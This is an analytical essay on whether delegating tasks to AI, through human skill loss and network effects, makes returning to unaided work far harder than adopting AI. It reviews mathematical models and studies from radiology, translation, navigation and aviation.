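# Skill loss, network effects and the difficulty of withdrawing from AI delegation

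## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

People who hand a task to an AI system stop practising it, and organisations that hand it over have less reason to hire and train people who can do it. As human skill weakens, AI looks better by comparison, which encourages more delegation. AI may also become more useful to each user as more people use it, which would attract more users. If both feedback loops are strong enough, a society could come to rely on AI under conditions that would not let it move back, a property that physicists and engineers call hysteresis.

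Breast screening is a good example because hospitals are already testing this kind of handover. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI read the mammograms first. Radiologists had 44% fewer exams to read, the screening found 29% more cancers, and false alarms did not rise. Results like these give hospitals good reason to be interested. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites in the United Kingdom is testing whether software can replace the second human reader.

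Suppose a radiology department has let AI do its first readings for five years and wants to stop, perhaps because the supplier has tripled the price. Three of its eight radiologists have retired, and the hospital has replaced only one. The others are used to seeing scans that the software has already scored, and they are probably out of practice at reading scans without a score. Something like this may have happened in colonoscopy. According to *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM, detection of precancerous lesions fell from 28.4% to 22.4% when doctors who routinely used AI had to work without it. The department's newest radiologist has never done a first reading alone. The booking system schedules women at a pace based on using the software, and the records system is set up to receive its scores. If the department cut its reading hours by 44%, the Swedish figure, it would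 need nearly 80% more hours than it now has to go back.

The department might well keep using the software at a price it would have rejected five years earlier. This could be hysteresis or only a slow, inconvenient transition, depending on how the terms are defined.

### Two thresholds

Delegation means having an AI system do a task that a person or team would otherwise do. Adoption, written x, is the share of people or organisations that delegate a given task. Unaided skill is how well a person performs the task without AI. It can be low because of skill atrophy, which is decline from lack of practice, or because the person never learned the task. Relearning is the recovery of a skill once practice resumes. The older radiologists in the example would have to relearn the task, while their newest colleague would have to learn it from scratch.

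The standard physical example of hysteresis is a thermostat. To hold a room near 20°C, an engineer may set the heating to come on below 18°C and go off above 22°C, so that it does not constantly switch on and off. Suppose, for simplicity, that the sensor is outdoors, where the heater cannot warm it. It is 19°C outside and the heating is off. When the air cools to 17°C, the heating comes on, and it stays on when the air returns to 19°C. The heating can therefore be either on or off at 19°C, depending on earlier temperatures.

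Hysteresis is the dependence of a system's state on its history, so that undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change. Bistability means that a system has two stable states under the same external conditions, as with a thermostat that can be either on or off between 18°C and 22°C.

In delegation, the stand-alone benefit, b, corresponds to the temperature. It is the value of AI-assisted work to someone who is the only user, on a scale where expert unaided work is worth 1. The adoption threshold is the value of b above which a population working without AI takes it up. The return threshold is the value below which a population relying on AI goes back to unaided work. If these are 1 and 0.6, experts work without AI while b is 0.8. A better model then raises b to 1.1, and everyone switches. When prices later rise and b drops back to 0.8, everyone keeps using AI because 0.8 is still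 above 0.6.

### Four things that look like hysteresis

A stone church is still cold in April, long after the weather has turned, because it adjusts slowly, but it will warm up in time. In principle, we can distinguish this kind of lag from a true second threshold by changing the conditions more and more gradually. A lag shrinks towards nothing, while the thermostat's four-degree gap stays the same however slowly the temperature changes. In practice, the test can take longer than anyone has. According to the Resilience Alliance database, a new wastewater plant cut the phosphorus flowing into Shagawa Lake in Minnesota from outside by 80% in 1973. By 1981 the lake had still not recovered from its oxygen-starved condition, because its own sediments kept releasing phosphorus. Those eight years without recovery are consistent with a second threshold, but also with a lake that needed twenty years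 to recover. A hospital that has failed to withdraw from AI delegation after two years would be just as hard to classify.

Path dependence is the broader idea that earlier outcomes affect later ones. It does not require a second stable state or a threshold. The political scientist Scott Page, in *Path Dependence* (2006), borrows an example from early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held the seat in a given year depended on who had held it before, but over the long run each man held it about equally often, whatever the order.

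A switching cost is what someone loses by changing from one option to another, such as the weeks a typist loses when moving to a new keyboard layout. It can cause hysteresis, because a typist who would lose more in retraining than they would gain from the new layout will keep the old one. Hysteresis can also arise when each individual's switching cost is almost zero. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. Once most of them keep left, a driver could move to the right in a second, but doing so would be dangerous. Small inducements to individual drivers will not shift the pattern, although a coordinated change would.

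Strict irreversibility is the strongest of these notions: no condition restores the old state, as with an extinct species. The word often means something weaker. *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change* (Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, 1999) sorts polluted lakes by how they respond when phosphorus input falls. Some recover immediately and in proportion to the cut. Hysteretic lakes recover only after extreme cuts that last for a time. Lakes in the irreversible class do not recover through phosphorus cuts alone, though another treatment might work. The claim about AI is that delegation is hysteretic. A society could return to its old state, but only by pushing conditions well past the point at which it adopted AI.

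### The argument in five premises

1. *Delegation erodes skill and staffing.* The best evidence would test the same people without AI before and after a period of reliance, next to a comparison group that never relied on it. For staffing, it would be counts of posts, trainees and vacancies in places that did and did not delegate.

2. *That erosion lowers the value of working without AI.* This needs a measure of what the lost skill was worth. A radiologist may get slower at a kind of reading that no longer matters, or lose accuracy that a week of practice restores. Neither would count for much. Trials of unaided work against AI-assisted work, judged by results and cost, would bear on it directly.

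3. *Wider use raises the value of using AI.* Such a rise is a network effect. To show it, a researcher would have to hold the tool and the task fixed and vary how many others use it. Rising use over time is weak evidence, because the tools improve over the same years and people copy each other anyway.

4. *Together these loops outweigh the forces against them, so that two stable states exist under the same conditions.* One opposing force is crowding, a fall in the value of AI-assisted work as more others use AI, for example because everyone's output becomes alike. Evidence would be estimates of all these strengths for the same task, or else pairs of similar organisations that face the same tools and prices and stay settled in opposite states.

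5. *Return is therefore far harder than adoption, on timescales that matter.* Here the evidence is organisations that tried to withdraw: how long they took, what they paid, and whether they had to wait for conditions much worse than those under which they adopted.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, because the first three could all be true of a society that would give up AI as readily as it adopted it.

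### Why falling skill is not enough

If the two thresholds coincide, a society will stop using AI once the conditions that made it worth adopting disappear. Even if people relied on AI completely and had very poor unaided skills, they would still be using it because it was currently the better option. Going back might be slow, but it would not require worse conditions than those under which AI was adopted. The claim therefore needs a gap between the thresholds, and a wide one if return is to be "far harder".

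Studies of skill loss do not measure that gap. Suppose a hospital sets a rule that software reads 60% of scans. The radiologists' skill falls to a lower level and stays there, then rises again if the hospital changes the share to zero. There is no loop, because the radiologists' decline cannot raise the 60%. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) prove for their model of a single user that a fixed share of delegation always leads to one stable skill level.

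Even with the loop in place, the size of the gap depends on things that a before-and-after test of skill leaves out. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a department will leave AI only if unaided work, averaged over the period it plans for, is worth more than AI-assisted work, and that skill recovers in a straight line once practice resumes. In department A, unaided skill has fallen from 1 to 0.8 and takes three months to recover. The shortfall averages 0.1 over those three months, so the department loses 0.025 of a year's expert work, or 0.005 a year when spread over five years. In department B, skill has fallen to 0.2 and takes three years to recover, so the department loses 1.2 years' expert work, or 0.24 a year over the same five years.

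| | Return threshold, five-year plan | Return threshold, one-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| Department A (0.8, three months) | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Department B (0.2, three years) | 0.76 | 0.33 |

With adoption at 1, department A has practically no gap, although its staff lost a fifth of their skill, a loss any competent study would detect. Department B has a large gap, and shortsighted management makes it much larger. The calculation also makes both departments look better off than they are, because it assumes that patients and budgets can withstand the dip and that some staff remain to retrain.

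Page argues that increasing returns, meaning benefits that grow as more people make the same choice, are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter in the long run. A network effect alone therefore does not show that early choices will have lasting effects.

### Where the idea comes from

The skill-loss half of the argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which discusses chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automated routine control and left the operator to monitor the process and take over when something went wrong. But physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be skilled at manual control. Such an operator may make the process swing around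 its target, then struggle to tell whether the fault lies in the plant or in their last correction. When an operator has to take over, the plant is usually already behaving oddly and needs more skill than average to control.

Bainbridge also noticed that the harm could be delayed by a generation. The people monitoring automated plants at the time were former manual operators, and the systems depended on skills that their successors could not be expected to have. One suggested remedy was a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. Returning to manual control was sometimes too easy. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual, presumably because they still had the skills to run it. *Ironies of Automation* supports the first premise and much of the second, but it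 does not describe two stable states.

The other half comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, whose 1983 working paper became a much-cited article in 1989. In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time, half of them inclined to each. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example. With no earlier users, a person who leans towards B gets a payoff of 10 from B and 8 from A, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. At first people follow their own taste, but because they arrive in random order, one technology can pull ahead. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who lean towards B do better with A, so everyone picks A from then on.

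This is lock-in, and it is close to what the third premise needs. Unlike in the AI case, however, each adopter in Arthur's working paper chooses once and permanently. The model explains why newcomers join the leader, but it has no return threshold because no adopter goes back.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that people who see a bad outcome coming, and can coordinate, have a strong incentive to avoid it. Puffert replies that in the usual cases of lock-in, nobody could foresee the payoffs. For AI, the objection seems stronger against skill loss than against network effects. A hospital can see its own radiologists losing skill and keep some of them in practice, but it has little say over what other hospitals use.

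Models that combine changing skill with the choice of whether to use AI are very recent. Huang and Vishnoi built one for a single user, and Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, built one for a population whose members copy each other. Both models have two stable states without any network effect.

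## How reliance and skill can trap a single user

The loop between skill and delegation is easiest to follow for one person working alone, because no one else's choices affect the outcome. Huang and Vishnoi consider someone who faces a steady stream of similar tasks, does some unaided and gives the rest to an AI system. A translator with a daily pile of contracts is one example. The translator's skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible unaided work. The translator gives a share p of the contracts to the AI, which has a fixed skill, a, on the same scale. The error on a contract is the squared distance from perfect work, so a translator with skill 0.6 has an average error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

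Two equations describe how skill and delegation change over time:

Rate of change of skill = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

Rate of change of delegation = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning, which grows with the share of contracts the translator still does and the room left to improve. The next term, Δps, represents forgetting, which grows with the share delegated and the skill there is to lose. Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor s(1 − s) at the front keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows its change near either end.

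In the second equation, delegation grows when the translator's error is larger than the AI's and shrinks when it is smaller, with κ setting the speed. The translator judges only by current results and ignores next year's skill.

### One resting point or two

Suppose first that the translator's agency fixes the share of contracts that go to the AI. Skill then settles where learning and forgetting balance, at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), where p is the share delegated and Δ is the decay strength. With a decay strength of 2, a translator who delegates a third of the work settles at skill 0.5, and one who delegates 60% settles at 0.25. For any given share, skill falls if it starts above the balance point and rises if it starts below, so it can settle at only one level.

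When the translator chooses how much to delegate, nothing changes only if skill is steady and the translator and the AI are equally good. If one were better, the delegated share would change. Only one point with some skill and some delegation meets both conditions. At that point, the translator's skill equals the AI's skill, a, and the delegated share is (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa), where Δ is the decay strength. With a decay strength of 2 and an AI of skill 0.5, the translator has skill 0.5 and delegates one third of the work.

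The translator will not stay there. If skill slips to 0.49, the AI looks slightly better by comparison, so the translator delegates more, practises less and loses more skill. If skill rises to 0.51, the translator delegates less, practises more and keeps improving. The only stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with total delegation.

A dividing line through the balance point separates the starting positions that lead to each outcome. The line never slopes downwards as skill increases, so a skilled translator can generally delegate more than a beginner before starting to slide. With an AI of skill 0.8, the balance point moves to a skill of 0.8 with only one ninth of the work delegated. A translator with skill 0.8 who delegates a fifth of the work would therefore drift towards full skill with the weaker AI but towards zero with the stronger one. Huang and Vishnoi prove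 that improving the AI never moves the line in the translator's favour. For any mix of partial skill and partial delegation, some imperfect AI is good enough to tip the translator into dependence.

Both outcomes are stable for every AI skill between 0 and 1. A fully skilled translator has no reason to start delegating until the AI's skill reaches 1, which is the adoption threshold. Once fully dependent, the translator has no reason to stop until the AI's skill falls to 0, the return threshold. The return threshold is this low because unused skill is assumed to decay to nothing. Huang and Vishnoi's more general equations allow unused skill to settle above 0. If it settles at 0.4, the translator will start working unaided again once the AI's skill drops below 0.4.

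The paper also considers a user who learns something by reading the AI's output. If this learning is half as strong as forgetting, a dependent translator keeps a third as much skill as the AI has, instead of none. The AI is still the better translator, so delegation continues.

### Why the loss is hard to notice

Huang and Vishnoi's standard example is a learner with skill 0.4 who delegates 30% of tasks to an AI of skill 0.5. The learner's average error is 0.36 unaided and about 0.33 with the AI's help, so delegating helps immediately. In the model, the learner's skill rises to about 0.43, then falls toward zero as the AI takes over all the tasks. The average error ends at 0.25, the same as the AI's.

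Someone who compares this final work with the first week's will see a real improvement. But without using the AI, the learner would have surpassed it and eventually made no errors. To notice the loss, the learner would need to compare themselves with how they would have done had they never used AI.

The advantage over the unaided learner ends, at the latest, when that learner would have caught up with the AI. In the example, catching up takes 0.74 of the model's time units. If the AI's skill is 0.8, it takes 5.1, so the gains can look genuine for about seven times as long, even though the risk of ending up dependent is higher.

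All of this assumes that a person who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect, and therefore better than any AI in the model. If a translator could never get beyond 0.7 and the AI is at 0.9, relying on it gives better translations indefinitely. The lost skill then matters only if the AI becomes worse, more expensive or unavailable.

### Availability and prior training

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute reaches a similar result in *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) by varying how available a tool is, from 0 to 1, rather than how good it is. In his model, competence is how well someone performs once the tool is gone, and reliance is the chance that they hand any given step to the tool. Competence grows with the steps people do themselves and shrinks with those they hand over. Reliance grows when the tool is available and competence has fallen below a threshold of about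 0.5. It falls when the tool is unavailable, and also falls slightly regardless of availability.

The temptation to use the tool rises steeply around that threshold, which produces two stable states. When availability is 0.6, competence can settle at either 0.99 or 0.19, with an unstable balance point at 0.67. As availability rises, the upper state and the unstable point move closer together until they meet and vanish at about 0.87, in what mathematicians call a fold. Past this fold, competence drops to around 0.07. Lowering availability to 0.8 does not restore competence, because the dependent state lasts until availability falls to a second fold at about 0.38.

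Krakauer finds the same two thresholds when comparing users with and without prior training. Someone with no training loses competence, or never builds it, once availability passes roughly 0.38, while a well-trained user stays competent until about 0.87. The thresholds match because an untrained person starts on the dependent side and stays there as soon as a dependent state exists, while a trained one stays competent until the competent state disappears. Two people with identical access to a calculator could therefore end up with very different arithmetic skills, depending on whether they learned to add before they got it. Krakauer recommends teaching arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding agents.

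Whether training helps in his model also depends on the tool's transparency, which is the fraction of its workings that a user can reconstruct in their head. An abacus or a map is transparent, and satellite navigation is opaque. Transparency limits how competent a user can become, and if that limit is below the temptation threshold, even experts become dependent.

This part is less convincing because it assumes that people learn only through the tool. The simulation caps users' starting competence at the tool's transparency, so in the simulation an expert navigator who buys an opaque device immediately becomes mediocre. Real navigators also learn from the streets and from wrong turns. Similarly, a radiologist who reads a scan unaided can learn from the biopsy result, even if the hospital's software is opaque.

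Krakauer's model does not always produce hysteresis either. When he adds a cost of acquiring and maintaining skill, the two folds merge once that cost exceeds a critical value. Competence is then lower at every level of availability, but it declines smoothly and recovers along the same path.

He also grades the evidence for each part of the model. He rates the evidence for skill decay, and for reliance leading to more reliance, as "strong". He rates the evidence for bistability as "moderate; indirect", citing work on pilots who seldom fly by hand, lose confidence and so leave the automation on. He considers this evidence only correlational and treats bistability as a prediction that still needs testing.

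His proposed test is to make a tool more available to a group of people until their unaided competence collapses, then make it less available again. If competence returns only at a much lower availability than the one at which it collapsed, that would be evidence of hysteresis. The experimenter would have to hold each level long enough to rule out a lag. Nobody appears to have run this test, or to have tested a population version of the model, in which universal competence and universal reliance are both stable.

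### Does relearning require existing skill?

In both models, people stay dependent because they keep choosing the tool. If someone took it away, they would practise and recover, at least up to Krakauer's ceiling. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026), three engineers from Kyungpook National University in South Korea, make the much stronger claim that even removing AI completely would not restore lost skills on any practical timescale. By their account, a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

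This result comes from the assumption that learning requires existing skill. The learning term multiplies the share of tasks people still do by their room for improvement and by their current skill plus a small constant (0.01), so learning nearly stops as skill approaches zero.

Park and colleagues defend this by pointing out that nobody can learn calculus without algebra. But the model makes learning depend on the lost skill itself, and someone who has forgotten calculus usually still knows some algebra. Every expert also started with none of the skill they now have. The model accounts for teachers and textbooks only through the constant, whose value of 0.01 was assumed, not measured.

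Even with this assumption, the claim about centuries does not follow. In their supplement, Park and colleagues state that someone with no skill would need about 2,000 time units without AI to regain half of full skill. Solving their equation with the same values gives about 92 units. The 2,000 figure matches a timescale they calculate from the speed of learning at zero skill, but learning speeds up as skill returns. In their sensitivity analysis, recovery takes 78 units with a constant of 0.01 and 28 with a constant of 0.25.

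For comparison, suppose that skill decays at a rate of 0.05, equal to the learning rate and near the middle of the tested range. Full delegation then takes 92 units of time to reduce skill from 1 to 0.01. If that loss took a decade, regaining half the skill would also take about a decade. This would still be a serious problem for a hospital or an airline, but the loss would be far from irreversible.

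Relearning is much slower if people are assumed to learn slowly when they have little skill. If every model has the same basic learning rate and the AI disappears, going from 1% of full skill to half takes 3.9 time units under Park and colleagues' equation and 5.6 under Huang and Vishnoi's, where the factor s(1 − s) has a similar effect. It takes only 0.7 under Krakauer's, in which people learn fastest when they know least. Huang and Vishnoi call their factor a modelling choice and do not claim that people really learn this way. Without it, their model still has the same two stable states, so a user can still be trapped, but recovering after the AI is gone is no longer extremely difficult.

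Park and colleagues' best-known result is that human skill collapses abruptly once AI capability passes about 0.85 relative to human experts. In their equations, however, the independent state stays stable until the AI matches a perfect human. The 0.85 figure comes from simulations with some randomness added, in which 100 people start with skills of around 0.8. An AI at 0.85 is already better than most of them at the start, so the threshold may partly reflect the starting skills chosen for the simulation.

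### Checking the data behind the irreversibility claim

Park and colleagues fit their model to four kinds of skill loss:

| Skill | Loss entered in the model | Period | Fitted forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
| Airline flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

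Each row fits one adjustable number to one data point, so the fit would have been just as good if the students had lost 3% or 70%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such fits have zero degrees of freedom, meaning no data are left to test the model. The rates also come from a simple decay formula, which has no threshold or second stable state.

Some of the losses in the table do not show that people lost a skill they already had. The mathematics figure comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a study of high-school students. As KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* explains, students who practised with ChatGPT scored 17% worse than classmates without it on a topic they were just learning. They had learned less, not lost a skill. A third group used a version that gave hints instead of answers,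 and did as well on the test as the students without AI. Park and colleagues describe this third group as having "recovered fully", but it had shown no earlier loss.

The source for navigation is *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020), which retested 13 of its 50 drivers after about three years. Drivers who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to decline more on one part of a maze test. The correlation was −0.68, with a wide interval from −0.91 to −0.10. On the combined score from both parts, the correlation was only −0.15, which could easily be chance. A correlation does not show the size of a decline, so it cannot by itself support the 30% that Park and colleagues enter.

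The flying figure is the weakest. Park and colleagues take it from *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), a study of what pilots think about while automation is flying the plane, not of how their skill changes over a 20-year career. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Casner and Schooler put 18 experienced pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and periodically asked what they were thinking about. Park and colleagues also treat a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill. If every pilot got slightly worse and fell just below the pass mark, the failure rate would be 100%, even though the average loss of skill was tiny.

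Only the colonoscopy figure looks close to what the model needs, because those doctors got worse at a task they could already do.

Park and colleagues also fit their model to mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school tests, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation with three parameters. However, they use internet adoption as their measure of delegation, and the series ends in the year ChatGPT came out, so the fit is not evidence about delegating work to AI. The average score across OECD countries fell from 500 to 472, and 17 points of that drop came after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic.

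Even a perfect measure of AI use would not fix this test, because Park and colleagues take the adoption figures from outside the model. Falling skill therefore cannot raise delegation, so the test leaves out the feedback loop. They accept that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the existence of two stable states or a threshold, and they call the threshold a hypothesis.

### Would foresight help?

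The users described so far have been shortsighted. A translator who foresaw losing the skill might keep practising even while the AI did better work.

*The Augmentation Trap* (2026), by Michael Caosun and Sinan Aral of the MIT Sloan School of Management, models a decision-maker who knows exactly how fast skill will fall. The decision-maker chooses how much AI to use to maximise total output, with later output counting for less. Skill moves towards a level set by the share of work done unaided, so a worker who uses AI for half of their work ends up with half of their potential skill. In the model, learning does not require any existing skill.

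Part of the AI's contribution is the same for every user, and part grows with the user's expertise. In drafting reports from templates, nearly all of the contribution is the same for everyone, so a senior partner gets little more from the AI than a new associate does. In advising clients on strategy, the AI is of little use alone but can be valuable to someone who knows what to ask.

A decision-maker with foresight may still adopt AI that eventually makes the worker less productive than before. Caosun and Aral's simplest case assumes that everyone gains equally from the tool. With a discount rate of 10% a year and an AI of middling strength, the best plan is to use AI for an eighth of the work. Output jumps by 11% at first, then falls as skill declines, and settles 1.6% below where it started. The plan is still best because the decision-maker values the early gains more than the small permanent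 loss.

Whether the worker is worse off overall depends on who decides how much to use AI. Caosun and Aral prove that workers who decide for themselves, and whose skill matters only for their output, never do worse over a lifetime than they would have without AI, because they could always have refused it. Managers may choose differently. In one example, a manager with a three-year horizon assigns 26% of the work to AI, while the worker would have chosen 14%. The worker's skill then settles at 75% of its potential instead of 86%.

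The results for novices and experts look more like those of Huang and Vishnoi. When AI largely replaces expertise, novices gain most from it, so they use it heavily and practise little. Experts use it sparingly and keep improving. Caosun and Aral find that if this effect is strong enough, novices fall to zero skill and experts reach their full potential. In their illustration, potential is 5 and the dividing line between the two groups is about 1.67.

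The dividing line of 1.67 in that illustration applies to someone who puts no value on future skill, so the illustration does not show foresight failing. At the stated discount rate, a novice who delegates everything produces 1.5 a year, which is worth 15 in total. A novice who gives up AI and practises does badly at first, but their output is worth 25 in total, so anyone with foresight would practise.

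However, a user with foresight can still be trapped. Suppose the same learning rule applies and AI does either the whole job or none of it. AI's output is worth b, and an expert's unaided output is worth 1. An expert adopts AI only if b is above 1. A user with no skill left has to accept poor output while relearning, which matters more the more impatient they are. If skill recovers at rate κ and the discount rate is δ, returning to unaided work is worthwhile only if b is below κ/(κ + δ).

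Caosun and Aral use an illustrative recovery rate of 0.3 a year, which means that a worker who stops using AI regains half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years. At that rate, the return threshold is 0.75 for a worker who discounts at 10% a year, 0.48 for the manager with a three-year horizon, and zero for someone who ignores the future completely. Foresight therefore narrows the gap but doesn't close it, unless the person is extremely patient or relearns almost instantly. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a follow-up that reproduces Caosun and Aral's results, uses the same learning rule.

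Other models with different assumptions also suggest that planning ahead helps only partly. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), when their skill is low, users who plan ahead put in more effort than shortsighted users, but their effort still falls as AI assistance increases. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a firm can preserve a worker's skill by keeping them involved, but the worker must be involved more as the AI becomes more reliable, because there are fewer failures to practise on.

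It may also be best not to practise at all. *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling* (Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo, 2025) considers people who sometimes have AI and sometimes have to manage without it. For some tasks they should use AI whenever they can, and for others they should refuse it. Which is better depends on how often the task comes up, how quickly the skill fades and how often AI is available.

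## How skill loss makes a population's return harder than its adoption

A translator working alone can compare AI only with their own work. Members of a profession can also see how their colleagues are doing, and many will copy whoever seems to be doing better. Lambiotte, of Oxford's Mathematical Institute, models a large population that behaves this way. In the basic model, the value of AI-assisted work doesn't depend on how many people use AI, so the two stable states come entirely from skill loss.

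Suppose that all the translators do the same kind of work, and each one either uses AI or doesn't. An unaided translation is worth the translator's own skill, s, which runs from 0 to 1. An AI-assisted translation is worth b, the stand-alone benefit, whoever produces it. Skill grows in translators who work unaided and fades in those who use AI:

Rate of change of skill without AI = λ(1 − s)

Rate of change of skill with AI = −λs

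When λ is 0.2 per week, a translator working without AI closes nearly a fifth of the remaining gap to full skill each week, and a translator using AI loses nearly a fifth of their remaining skill. Beginners therefore learn fastest, which is not the case in Park and colleagues' equations.

From time to time, say once a week, each translator looks at one colleague at random. If the colleague works the other way, the translator may copy them:

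Chance of copying = 1/2 + β/2 × (value of colleague's work − value of own work)

β sets how much results matter, and Lambiotte mostly uses 0.8. A translator whose work is worth 0.5 would then copy a colleague whose work is worth 0.9 about two times in three.

Translators can copy a colleague's way of working but not the skill behind it. A translator who has used AI for years may see a colleague's excellent unaided translation, give up AI to work the same way, and produce a bad translation.

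### Why the two thresholds differ

Adding up all this copying gives an equation for adoption, x, with time in weeks:

Rate of change of adoption = βx(1 − x)(b − m)

Here m is the average skill of the translators who work without AI. The average skill of the whole population does not appear, because nobody sees what an AI user could do unaided.

In a population of experts, m is 1, so AI spreads only if b is above the adoption threshold of 1. How fast skill fades doesn't affect this threshold, because nobody has lost any skill yet.

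Now suppose everyone has used AI for so long that nobody has any skill left, and one translator stops using it. Lambiotte calls this person a holdout. About once a week, the holdout looks at a colleague, who almost certainly uses AI, and may go back to it. Also about once a week, an AI user looks at the holdout and may copy them. Since both kinds of look are equally frequent, the outcome depends on which is more likely to lead to copying.

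If b is 0.3 and a holdout has a skill of 0.1, an AI user who looks at the holdout will copy them with probability 0.42, while the holdout will go back to AI with probability 0.58. Once the holdout's skill reaches 0.5, the two probabilities swap. Converts become holdouts, also starting with no skill. Holdouts make more than one convert each, on average, if their average skill over the time they hold out is above b. They then multiply as an infection does, and the population returns to unaided work. If they average fewer than one convert each, they die out.

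This average is easy to calculate when results have almost no influence on copying, a case known as weak selection. A holdout then gives up at a rate of 0.5 a week, whatever their skill. The persistence ratio, ρ, is the relearning rate divided by this rate of giving up, so here it is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. After t weeks, a holdout's skill is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging that over the time that holdouts last gives:

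Return threshold = ρ/(1 + ρ)

When ρ is 0.4, the threshold is 0.29. It rises to 0.32 when β is 0.8, because the least skilled holdouts are the most likely to give up, and those who remain are better translators. If people relearn twice as fast, ρ is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.49. Lambiotte checked this by simulating 20 unskilled holdouts among 10,000 AI users. With ρ at 0.4, the holdouts' chance of bringing adoption below half disappeared as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

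These translators would adopt AI once b passed 1, but would not give it up until b fell to 0.32. If skill never faded, a holdout would be an expert from the first day and both thresholds would be 1.

Return is easier when people rarely change their habits. If translators reconsidered every four weeks instead of every week, a holdout would have four times as long to relearn before giving up. ρ would be 1.6, and the weak-selection threshold would be 0.62 instead of 0.29. The return would be slower, though, because AI users would also look at holdouts less often. If people change so often that no holdout regains any skill, the return threshold falls to zero. Lambiotte notes that models which follow only a population's average skill, such as Park and colleagues', correspond to this extreme. Those models are therefore pessimistic partly because they omit the skill advantage that a person who stops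 using AI gains over their colleagues.

### Estimating the persistence ratio

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, who built a similar model independently, give a formula for estimating ρ from data:

ρ = ln 2 × persistence of AI-use choices ÷ half-life of unpractised skill

Persistence is roughly how long a person's present choice remains a guide to their later ones. The half-life is how long a skill takes to lose half its value without practice. With a half-life of six months, the weak-selection formula gives:

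| Persistence of choices | ρ | Return threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Six months | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Two years | 2.8 | 0.73 |

Some of the necessary data already exist. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) compares 46,067 pairs of consecutive survey answers about AI use at work, drawn from a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US employees. By the next survey, 7.1% of frequent users and 17.5% of occasional users had stopped using AI, while 24.6% of non-users had started.

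If we treat all users as one group, these figures imply a persistence of about 2.2 survey intervals. The surveys were a year apart until spring 2025 and three months apart after that, so the persistence is between 6.5 and 26 months. Krakauer estimates from a meta-analysis that unpractised cognitive skills have a half-life of about 48 days. Together, these estimates put ρ between 2.9 and 11.5 and the return threshold between 0.74 and 0.92, which suggests a gap, but not an enormous one.

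The estimate is very rough. The survey measures AI use in general, so a translator who goes back to translating contracts unaided but still uses AI for emails counts as a continuing user. This makes choices about a single task seem more persistent than they are. Careless answers make them seem less persistent, because they look like changes of behaviour. The panel also covers a period when AI use was growing quickly, whereas the formula assumes that adoption has settled.

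The half-life is a bigger problem because it measures how fast people forget, while a holdout's success depends on how fast they relearn. The formula treats the two speeds as equal. If relearning were ten times slower than forgetting, the lower estimate of the return threshold would fall from 0.74 to 0.22.

### Fast forgetting and slow relearning

Lambiotte also lets skill loss and relearning happen at different speeds. The return threshold then depends only on relearning, because once everyone has lost the skill completely, a holdout starts from nothing, whether the loss took a month or a decade. In the simulations, making skills fade four times as fast did not change the value of b at which holdouts stopped succeeding.

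The speed of forgetting matters when some people use AI and others don't. Suppose b is 0.6, so that both states are stable. At some level of adoption between them, the translators working without AI have an average skill of exactly 0.6, and adoption neither rises nor falls. If a few more people use AI, a larger share of the non-users have only recently stopped using it and are still relearning. The average skill of non-users drops below 0.6, AI looks better by comparison, and adoption keeps rising. With slightly fewer AI users, the average rises above 0.6 and adoption keeps falling.

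This balance point is at 71% adoption when skills fade half as fast as people relearn them, 59% when the speeds are equal, and 48% when skills fade twice as fast. A population that forgets quickly therefore tips into dependence with fewer AI users, even though b has to fall just as far to bring it back.

A hospital that measures how fast its doctors lose their unaided accuracy learns something about how easily the profession might tip into delegating to AI. To find out how hard it would be to return, the hospital would have to take the AI away for a while and measure how quickly the doctors regained their accuracy.

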